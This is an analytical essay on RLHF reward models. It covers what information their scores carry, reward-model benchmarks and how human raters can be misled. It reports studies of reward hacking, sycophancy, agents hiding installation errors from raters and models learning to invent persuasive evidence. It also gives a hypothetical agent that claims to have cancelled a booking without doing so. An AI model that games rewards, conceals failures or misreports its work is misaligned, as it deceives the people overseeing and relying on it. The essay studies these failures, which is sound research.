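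The same question came up in a 2024 online debate about whether older warnings about reinforcement learning apply to chatbots. One participant said that RLHF, where people rate a network's outputs directly, is very different from historical reinforcement learning, where the network acted in the world and received a reward from "a function of the world". Another answered that the important contrast was between online learners, which produce new behaviour during training and get feedback on it, and offline learners, which work from a fixed dataset. This participant attributed the well-known failures to the instability of online learning, citing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points and never finished the race. In a further reply, a participant agreed that offline learners seem robust, but attributed this to training data that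 contain no attempts at anything new, which makes it little reassurance when developers want systems that do new things.

Both contrasts are real, and they cut across each other.

| | Reward from judging the response | Reward from measuring what followed |
|---|---|---|
| Online | PPO against a reward model | A program that plays whole games of Go |
| Offline | DPO on stored comparisons | Learning drug doses from old hospital records |

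Under PPO the policy keeps writing new responses, but the same reward model scores them, so training adds no information about the world. The hospital records do contain such information, even though they are fixed, because they include which patients recovered. CoastRunners is similar to the Go program in that its reward was a function of the world in the first participant's sense. The reward came from the game's own score, and the agent exploited it.

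### Rewards as readings

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, contains an objection that applies to both columns of the table. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system aim at particular things in the world, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward. For example, he says nobody can name a function of a webcam's image such that every world that produces the right image is safe.

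Silver and Sutton's health assistant has the same difficulty. The user's watch might give the same reading when the user sleeps for eight hours as when the user is up all night and a sleeping housemate wears the watch. Any reward computed from the reading would then be the same in both situations. As long as the assistant only suggests bedtimes, the second situation is rare and the reading is a good guide to how the user slept. If the assistant could bring about either situation and the second was easier, it could make the second the usual one. The reliability of a measurement therefore depends partly on how much the policy can do.

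Yudkowsky's objection therefore gives no reason to prefer grounded rewards. It also concerns what a trained system comes to pursue, which even a reward computed from the true state would not settle.

### From no input to no information

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick find that information is lost between the text a rater sees and the single number that scores it. They distinguish costs, rewards and preferences, which RLHF conflates. Control engineers minimise a cost that they compute from a machine's measured state. In reinforcement learning, a reward comes from an environment. A preference is a person's ordering of some options. RLHF treats a model of many people's preferences as a reward for any piece of text.

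Preference data leaves out the raters' reasons. One rater may reject a response that recommends the number 40 bus because she knows the bus runs away from the museum, and another may reject it because it is curt. The dataset records the same choice for both, so the reward model has to infer from other examples whether the wrong directions or the curt tone led to the rejection, and it may infer wrongly.

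The raters' choices also carry little information. A single comparison conveys at most one bit. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking of nine conveys at most about 18.5 bits. Even if each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in the InstructGPT reward data had nine responses and no ties, all the rankings together would hold at most about 76 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A 2024 post, *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, argues that people cannot give good enough feedback fast enough. This treats the feedback claim as a matter of degree, and the arithmetic gives it some support. But the limit applies only to the raters' choices. The texts they compared, and the text the network was trained on beforehand, hold far more information.

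The world is not an input to the reward model, but we need another premise to conclude that the score contains no information about the world. Write the score as r_θ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the response and θ is the reward model's weights. It would be enough for x, y and θ, taken together, to be independent of the state of the world, w. That premise is false of any ordinary reward model, because its weights would have been different if Sydney were the capital of Australia.

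Information theory gives the most that the critics can have. With I(a; b) for the information that a carries about b, in bits,

I(r_θ(x, y); w) ≤ I(x, y, θ; w)

A reward model's score cannot contain more information about the world than the text and the model's weights do. It therefore cannot reflect a change made last night, such as a renumbering of the bus routes, but it could reflect anything that was known before the model was trained.

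How much information raters supply about the world depends on how often they are right. Suppose they compare a true answer with a false one, and nothing else indicates which is true, so identifying it takes one bit of information. If they pick the true answer 90% of the time, their choice supplies about 0.53 bits. A reward model that reproduces their choices supplies the same amount, even though its only input is the text of the two answers. At 70% accuracy the figure is 0.12 bits, and at 50% it is zero. Below 50%, the choices are informative again, but they favor the false answer. If fluent falsehoods fooled raters 90% of the time, the reward would still carry about 0.53 bits about which answer is true, and it would train the policy to write the false one.

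## The case that text and training data bring the world in

A reward model can score "Paris is the capital of France" above "Lyon is the capital of France" even though it receives only the question and the answer. Pretraining made "Paris" a likely word after "the capital of France is", and the raters' choices then taught the network that people generally prefer the right capital. This is the basic argument against the content claim, which is that no knowledge of the world affects a reward model's scores.

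### How a fact gets into a score

A reward model can learn to favour true answers about France even if the raters never saw a question about France. Suppose they compared answers about Peru and Kenya and preferred the true ones. Training adjusts the weights to make those choices probable, and one way to do that is to raise the score of any statement that agrees with what the network already stores. The same weights would then favour Paris as the capital of France. The raters could hardly have taught the network its geography. All the rankings behind InstructGPT held at most about 76 kilobytes of information, while the weights of its 6-billion-parameter reward model fill about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most of the facts must come from pretraining, and the raters' choices mainly determine how much those facts affect the score.

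A reward model can therefore be more accurate than its raters. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and suppose the network can tell which is which and scores answers as r = a · t. If raters pick the true answer 70% of the time, training sets the predicted probability to match:

σ(2a) = 0.7, so 2a = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The true answer now scores 0.85 higher on every question. The reward model ranks it first every time, although its raters did so only 70% of the time.

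This works if the raters make mistakes at random. Suppose instead that they always choose the popular answer, which is false on 30% of the questions. They are still right 70% of the time, but a network that stores what people commonly believe can now predict every choice by scoring popularity. Training will favour scoring popularity because it fits the data better, and the reward model will repeat the raters' mistakes exactly. Pretraining supplies knowledge of both the facts and the misconceptions, since a large body of text contains both.

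Some preference data reflects whether an answer is correct without relying on a rater's judgement. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes how developers build comparisons for mathematics by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. He also warns that the chosen answer in ordinary preference data is often only better than the alternative. Both may be wrong, and the rater may have picked the clearer or less wrong one. A reward model can learn a relative judgement from such a pair, but that judgement does not establish that the chosen text is true.

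### Raters who check

How well the raters' choices reflect the truth depends on how the raters work. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions using a text-only web browser, probably had the most careful rating procedure of the early RLHF projects. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the model quote passages from the pages it visited and attach them to its answer as references. The raters saw these references, and the reward model's input included them along with the question and answer.

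OpenAI and its suppliers hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, after giving each a paid trial of a few hours. For each of two answers, a contractor read the answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the evidence supported it. The contractor then compared the two answers on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence, and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, contractors had to complete the full procedure for only one comparison in ten. In the rest, they could skip everything but the verdict. The reward model was trained only on the verdicts.

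A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, far longer than the few seconds per judgement that one critic attributed to RLHF. At that rate, the 21,548 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours. Even so, contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's raters. Ten minutes and a set of references still left plenty of room for disagreement, though the two agreement rates come from different tasks and so don't show that checking was useless.

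Nakano and colleagues asked contractors to judge whether each claim in an answer was supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge. They did not require contractors to establish whether the answer was true, because they thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective. Facts about the world therefore affected the reward through published pages. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time, beating GPT-3 on both measures. It also told one questioner, based on an unreliable page, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing.

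More recent rating data also contains a lot of disagreement about facts. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which several people rated the correctness of the same response from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of the responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings. Some of those raters must have been mistaken about the facts or have used the scale differently. Such data still carries information about what is true, but it is quite noisy, and it is noisiest where raters have no way to check.

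### A score as a forecast

The examples so far concern facts that were settled before anyone wrote the response. Silver and Sutton's main complaint was about what happens afterwards. But if raters prefer the response they expect to lead to better results, the reward model learns their forecast.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives this idea a mathematical form. The usual theory assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the reward earned in each. Knox and his co-authors instead assume that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and each step earns −1 until it reaches a goal. Two clips each last two steps, so both earn −2, and the usual theory predicts that people will choose between them at random. But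 the agent moves two steps closer to the goal in the first clip and two steps further away in the second. Almost anyone would prefer the first clip because of what will happen after it ends.

The quantity that captures this is the advantage. For a prompt x and a response y it is

A*(x, y) = Q*(x, y) − V*(x)

where Q*(x, y) is the total reward to expect from giving response y and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V*(x) is the highest value of Q* that any response to x can achieve. The best response has an advantage of 0, and every worse response has a negative one.

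Suppose a visitor to a town with two museums asks for the bus to the museum, and is equally likely to mean either. Guessing is worth +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, so it is worth 0 on average. Asking which museum loses 0.1 for the annoyance but allows a correct answer on the next turn, so it is worth 0.9 overall. A rater who considered only the immediate effect would prefer the guess, 0 to −0.1. A rater who looked ahead would see advantages of −0.9 for the guess and 0 for the question, and under the Bradley–Terry formula would prefer the question with probability σ(0.9), or about 0.71.

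Because V*(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when a rater compares two responses:

A*(x, y₁) − A*(x, y₂) = Q*(x, y₁) − Q*(x, y₂)

A reward model fitted to forward-looking choices therefore learns Q*, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and that comparisons cannot determine. Choosing the highest-scoring response on each turn is then the right policy for the whole conversation, even though training covers only one response at a time. Knox and colleagues argue that this may explain why the method behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 works so well. Its developers scored each turn as if nothing came after it, which amounts to setting the discount factor between turns to 0. They gave no reason for this setting, but it is correct if the scores are advantages.

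This weakens the objection that RLHF rewards only one step at a time, but it does not make the rater's forecast accurate. The example assumed that the model would answer correctly once it knew which museum the visitor meant. If it would then name the right bus only half the time, asking is worth −0.1, less than guessing, but a rater who imagines a competent follow-up will still prefer asking. And if every rater overestimates a sleep routine, scores based on its long-term benefits will be just as wrong as scores based on its short-term ones.

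The evidence for the theory comes from outside language models. In earlier work, Knox and co-authors found that it fitted people's choices between clips of behaviour better than the usual theory did. The 2023 experiments used small grid worlds and preferences generated by the theory itself. For chatbots, the paper offers only an argument. In the grid worlds, treating advantages as ordinary rewards and adding them up over time could cause problems. The learned scores contain errors, and if the scores along some loop add up to more than zero, the agent gains by going round it forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent gains by finishing as soon as it can, even when it ought to continue. Using the scores as advantages gave different results from using them as rewards in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the loop total predicted the better method in 73 of those.

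The scores have an arbitrary zero point, which is harmless when a developer trains on one response at a time. But if a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, then by the same reasoning as in the grid worlds, the chatbot could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short, depending on where the zero fell.

### Pairs that differ in a fact

To test whether knowledge affects a reward model's scores, researchers give it a correct and an incorrect response and see which scores higher. If nothing else about the responses indicates which is correct, a model without the relevant knowledge will be right half the time.

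*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains such pairs for conversation, mathematics, code and safety. For the conversation pairs, GPT-4o wrote a correct response to a factual prompt and was then prompted to insert an error. Human annotators checked that the first version was accurate and the second was not, and fewer than 200 of the original 519 prompts remained. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, in which one system is in several states at once. The altered response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a link between particles. One reward model of the time scored the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer that added a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

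To separate the effect of correctness from that of style, Liu and colleagues produced each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists) and paired correct and incorrect responses across all of them. The best model on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 74.7% of the time when the two styles matched. This rose to 89.0% when the correct response had the richer style and fell to 46.6% when the incorrect response had it. The model's scores therefore reflected correctness to some extent, but length and formatting could outweigh it. When the incorrect response had the richer style, the model chose correctly only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so a policy trained against it could have learned to write detailed, formatted answers that were wrong.

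*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) collected pairs of responses to difficult questions with known answers and labelled each pair by objective correctness. According to a survey, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 350 pairs, and the reward models tested were 59% to 64% accurate. GPT-4o, used as a judge, did only slightly better than chance.

The choice is harder in *RewardBench 2* (2025), because most cases have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing succeeds only a quarter of the time. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six groups, one of which tests factuality. *RewardBench 2* finds that factuality, mathematics and precise instruction following are the hardest groups for the top models, so a model's overall score probably overstates how well it judges factuality.

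Wang and colleagues published a table in September 2026 that covers all three benchmarks. Its last column has the table's highest score on each.

| Accuracy in % | Guessing | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 50 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 50 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | about 25 | 64.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 |

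The Skywork model dates from 2025, and the table omits the newest language models that developers use as judges, such as Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which *JudgeProfile* (2026) runs on the same benchmarks. These scores are therefore a lower limit on what a judge can do in 2026. Scores for the same model can also differ between tables. The reward model FsfairX scores 67.0 on RM-Bench in the 2024 paper and 71.7 in the 2026 table. But the rise from 70.1, the best average in 2024, to 82.6 is too large to be explained by differences of that size alone. On every row, the Skywork model also beats a reward model with almost nine times as many parameters, which suggests that the training data and the underlying language model matter more than size.

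JudgeBench is the cleanest test of the content claim, because correctness alone determines its labels. With 350 pairs, a score near 73% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the result. But a judge that is right 73.4% of the time provides only about 0.16 of the one bit needed to identify the correct response. The questions are hard by design, and a reward model would do far better on easy ones, such as what the capital of France is.

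### Removing the question

A reward model could do well on such tests by recognising what good work looks like, without relating it to the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and they counted how often that solution was correct. They then repeated the selection after deleting the problem from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with a different problem. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that were correct, averaged over four sets of problems.

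| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Right problem | Problem deleted | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters, 16 solutions | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, scoring whole solutions, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring step by step, 8 solutions | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the problem, the reward models still gave about 71% to 81% of the improvement they had given with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that the field has overestimated how well they understand the question.

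The last column is evidence against a strong version of that conclusion. Substituting a different problem wiped out the whole improvement, which would not have happened if the Llama models' scores did not depend on the problem. Changing only the numbers in a problem also changed the Skywork model's scores a great deal, more than deleting the problem did. Deletion more likely had a small effect because a worked solution usually repeats most of the problem. If a solution begins "the train covers 120 km in 2 hours", a reader who knows arithmetic can infer most of the problem and check the rest of the solution.

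Even on the paper's interpretation, checking coherence takes knowledge, since a network can identify "120 ÷ 2 = 80" as incoherent only if it has learned something about division. The experiment does show that a high score may mean only that a solution is a sound answer to some problem, not necessarily the one the user posed. These reward models also differ from those in ordinary RLHF because their developers trained them to predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. And a mathematical problem contains all the facts needed to solve it, so the results reveal little about whether reward models have learned facts about the world, such as a museum's opening hours.

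### What else the score reflects

Reward models also learn other things that raters like, such as agreement, and these can outweigh knowledge of the facts. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on conversations in which a user stated a false belief. It preferred a response that endorsed the belief to a plain correction in about 95% of cases. It usually preferred a fuller correction, which explained why the belief was false, to the endorsement, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still chose the endorsement about 45% of the time.

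That preference model is long out of date, but the cause of its scores persists because raters still like to hear that they are right. The condition derived in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* implies that scores like these would push a policy towards agreeing with its users wherever agreement earned a higher score on average. Lambert still lists sycophancy among the biases to watch for in preference data, and says that such biases often fall outside the criteria developers think to give raters. He also mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. A rater who has just stated an opinion in the prompt has a reason to like the response that shares it.

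Reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones can also show a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on sets of true and false statements and then had them score political statements. The models tended to score left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, even though no raters had been asked for a political opinion, and the tendency was stronger in larger models. It may come from associations learned in pretraining or from patterns in how the true and false statements were written. In either case, the scores reflected something besides truth, so training on purely factual data may not be enough to produce a purely factual reward.

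It is less clear how a reward model represents any of this inside its network. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a post from early 2024, said that researchers did not know the most basic things about how reward models work. It reported a publicly available model's scores for longer and longer pieces of one sentence. "I love to walk" scored −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305. The full sentence, which went on to ask what the reader likes, scored 1.298, lower than the 2.377 for the fragment that ended at "what do you". These erratic scores show how little the network's behaviour resembles looking up facts in a table, but they do not show that the scores of complete responses are arbitrary, because developers train reward models on complete responses.

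Wang and colleagues froze the network of the FsfairX reward model and replaced its output layer, which turns the network's final vector into a score, with a small new network that they trained. The new network received information about the prompt and response only through that vector. On a set of questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and code, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.8%. On JudgeBench it rose from 56.6% to 58.6%, a gain small enough to be chance, and on RM-Bench it fell from 71.7% to 68.8%. The vector seems to hold some information about correctness that the original output layer did not use. But the new network had its own training data, 569,000 responses rated for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities, and it may have learned a better way to weigh the same evidence.

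### What no frozen score can reflect

The content claim, that no knowledge of the world affects a reward model's scores, is false as stated. If it were true, a reward model could not reach 73% on JudgeBench, and swapping the problem in a mathematics test could not ruin its selections. The claim holds only in a narrower form. The knowledge in a score is general and dated, and style or flattery can outweigh it. Higher benchmark accuracy cannot make that knowledge specific or current, because identical text gets an identical score.

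In the simplest case, something changes after training, such as the numbering of the buses, and the score goes out of date. Human judgements can go out of date too. In an evaluation that was not part of training, Nakano and colleagues had people compare WebGPT's answers with answers from Reddit, and told them to accept any answer that had been accurate at some time in the previous ten years. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. This rule was fair to answers written in different years, but a reward model trained on it would give the same score to a current answer and one from nine years earlier.

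Even a reward model that has just finished training has no access to a user's private circumstances. Suppose two people send the same prompt asking what to take for a headache, and one has kidney disease but doesn't mention it. A response recommending ibuprofen gets the same score in both conversations, although the drug can harm damaged kidneys. At best, a well-informed reward model can score the response by its average effect on everyone who might send that prompt. This may favour a response that first asks about other conditions, which would be a real improvement, but the reward model would still have no information about which of the two users sent the prompt.

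Some reward models can signal that a score is unreliable. Wang and colleagues built one that gives each response a range of scores, and they used the overlap between ranges to identify doubtful choices. When they discarded the most doubtful 30%, accuracy on the rest rose from 50.8% to 57.0% for mathematics and from 60.9% to 62.9% for a broad test of knowledge. This helps with questions that are hard for the network, but it would not help with the renumbered bus, because the old number would appear as certain as it did before the change.

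Actions are the most awkward case for this argument, and AI agents now book, buy and send things for their users. Suppose an agent ends its work with the sentence "I have cancelled your booking", which is worth +1 to the user if true and −1 if false. If past agents who wrote it had cancelled the booking 90% of the time, a well-trained reward model would score the sentence at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that writes the sentence without contacting the hotel gets the same score for less work. The reward model cannot distinguish the two agents using knowledge about hotels, however extensive. It could do so if its input included the hotel's confirmation, as long as the agent had no way of writing the confirmation itself.

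## Whether raters can see what a response is about

In 2017 OpenAI used people's choices between video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that some raters approved of clips in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball on video. Their choices still depended on the world, since a hand far from the ball would not have fooled them. The feedback claim was therefore false of these raters in general, though it held for anything the video did not show.

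### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such raters. An agent acts and produces a sequence of states s, whose true value to the rater is the return G(s). The rater sees only some observations o(s), such as a video or a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability that the sequence s′ happened given those observations. If raters compare expected returns under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise, a reward model fitted to enough of their choices learns, up to a constant,

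G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

The misinformed raters in the shop example scored answers by a formula of the same form, but here the agent's actions affect the evidence as well as the outcome. The agent can earn a higher score by doing better work or by producing observations that suggest better work.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing the drivers adds 1 point, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages suppressed. A failure then subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the user dislikes concealment. The log shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had stopped there.

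Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks a hidden failure and a deliberate stop are equally likely. She values that log at 0.5 × (1 − 6) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

| What the agent does | True average return | Average return as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA, errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

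RLHF would train the agent to suppress errors unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a short log conceals a failure.

But a more suspicious rater can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, for a return of 1. But the rater's expected return for the resulting log is 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. An attempt to install CUDA that leaves any errors visible averages −2.5, and the rater estimates this correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater prefers it to a log that might conceal a failure.

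Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both using two errors, without requiring the agent to intend anything. A sequence's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G; each is zero when the difference goes the other way. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than a reference policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

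Write J(π) for a policy's true average return, J_obs(π) for its average return as the rater sees it, and E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) for its two average errors. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Suppose RLHF prefers some policy to the truly best one. That policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. The paper's main theorem is that when each state always produces the same observation, any such mistake involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same choices.

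The theorem does not establish how often RLHF makes such mistakes. The paper's experiments used two tiny environments with simulated raters, and the trained agents switched between behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted. The theory also assumes that the rater does not know which policy produced the observations. A rater who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment would estimate every policy's average value correctly, even if she saw nothing. In the first CUDA example, if she knew that the agent always suppresses errors, she would read a short log as a failure worth −5. She would then value suppression at 3.0, its true value, and rate showing the errors higher. Raters therefore don't need a full view of the world if their beliefs about the policy stay accurate, but training keeps changing the policy.

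### Working back from beliefs to values

If a developer knew what raters believed, they could treat each approval as applying to what the rater thought had happened. For example, if a rater approves of a clip because she thinks the hand is holding the ball, she values holding the ball, and training could reward that.

Lang and colleagues find that a developer cannot always recover the full true return in this way, even with unlimited choices and exact knowledge of the raters' beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. From a rater's choices, the developer can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Suppose she thinks them equally likely and values each at 10. A reward function that gives 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for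 success without suppression predicts the same choices, and an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

The matrix Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence, and the matrix B averages those returns over the rater's beliefs. The rater's choices determine the return up to a constant and any element of ker B ∩ im Γ, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. It contains every change in returns that a change in rewards can produce without altering any of the rater's averages. When the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant, and a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen a wrong policy. It found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

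People do not hold probabilities over every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré instead use beliefs about features, the few properties of an episode that matter to the rater. The true return is the sum of the values of the features that are present. The rater's score sums the same values over the features she believes are present. Suppose an agent tidies a computer, and the two features are "task done" and "files lost". A rater gives 10 when a report leads her to believe the task is done and nothing is lost, and −10 when it leads her to believe the task is done but files are lost. The task must then be worth 10 and the loss −20. If the agent secretly deletes files in another episode and she scores it 10, a developer who knows what she believed and what happened can correct the score to −10.

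This would not work if no report had ever made her suspect a deletion, because her scores would then contain no information about how much she minds losing files. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the raters' beliefs together linearly span the combinations of features that can occur. Raters must sometimes believe that a deletion has happened, but they do not have to notice every one.

The recovered return depends on what happened, not on what the rater saw, so the correction requires a record of what happened. A reward model that receives only the same log as the rater cannot apply the correction, even with a perfect account of her beliefs. Developers also lack such an account. Lang and Forré suggest building an approximate one from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and they leave the experiment to others.

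The missing state can also be internal to the rater. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a rater's choices depend on an internal state that changes over time and that the learner does not observe. Lang and colleagues compare this internal state to an emotional one. A rater who has just read five evasive answers may reject a sixth that she would have accepted at the start of the day. Giving her more information about the world would not remove that source of error.

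### A test with real raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on two tasks with known answers and measured how the training affected people's ability to judge the results.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers to their own prompts, and the other was a task-specific model trained on people's evaluations of arguments about the same kind of question. In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark.

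After training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The raters did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table gives percentages before and after RLHF, except for the first row, which gives the change in percentage points.

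| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, so most of the extra approval was not due to better output. Raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The trained question-answering model was better at inventing evidence and at sticking to one side of an argument. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, which raters found hard to follow, so they relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, a wrong program passed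 every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

A story of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words, so a person who reads 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of it in three minutes. These raters had access to everything that decided the answer but did not have time to read it all. The theory of partial observability applies to them only if what they managed to read counts as the observation.

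As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers and on the full set of program tests. These models became more accurate, and raters accepted their wrong outputs much less often than those of models trained on the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The programming result is weak evidence against reward models because that part of the experiment did not use one. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated raters by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward came from running code, and it failed because two easy tests miss most errors.

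### The missing story

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They reported them in 2026 on the blog of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the paper, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument to be scored, but not the story. The policy received only a fragment of each story, because the code cut it off after several hundred tokens. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to determine the answer. In their own runs of the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

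The policy had little chance to become more accurate. If it could work out the answer to 13% of the questions and guessed between two options on the rest, its best possible accuracy was about 57%. It could still learn to sound convincing, and the reward models couldn't check whether a convincing argument matched the story.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll then repeated the training with the general type of reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.) The reward also rose, so the policy was no longer gaining reward at the expense of accuracy.

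To find out which change was responsible, they kept the new model and the other fixes but removed the stories, so the policy again saw only fragments of them and the reward model saw none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories account for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, even though both main faults were back. This contradicts the claim in the post's summary that those two faults entirely explain the original reward hacking. The new model or one of the smaller fixes must also have mattered, but they did not run the tests that would show which.

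This is the most direct evidence on whether a reward model's input matters, because the experimenters gave the reward model the deciding text in one condition and withheld it in another. But they also changed the policy's input, and a policy that has only a fragment of the story cannot answer well under any reward. The informative condition would give the full story to the policy and none of it to the reward model, and nobody has reported running it. That arrangement taught the policy to ignore the status page in the shop example, and here it might teach the policy to argue for whichever answer sounds better.

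Giving the reward model the story leaves the input claim standing, just as adding the status page did, because both are text.

According to Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, the original team defended the reward model's limits as part of the design, since real evaluators often work with limited information. The first author added that the human judges in the earlier study, whose evaluations trained the task-specific reward model, had not seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions that the story was missing. That last point is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them, but the paper does not discuss the omission. The defence is also less convincing for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to withhold the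 material those answers depend on.

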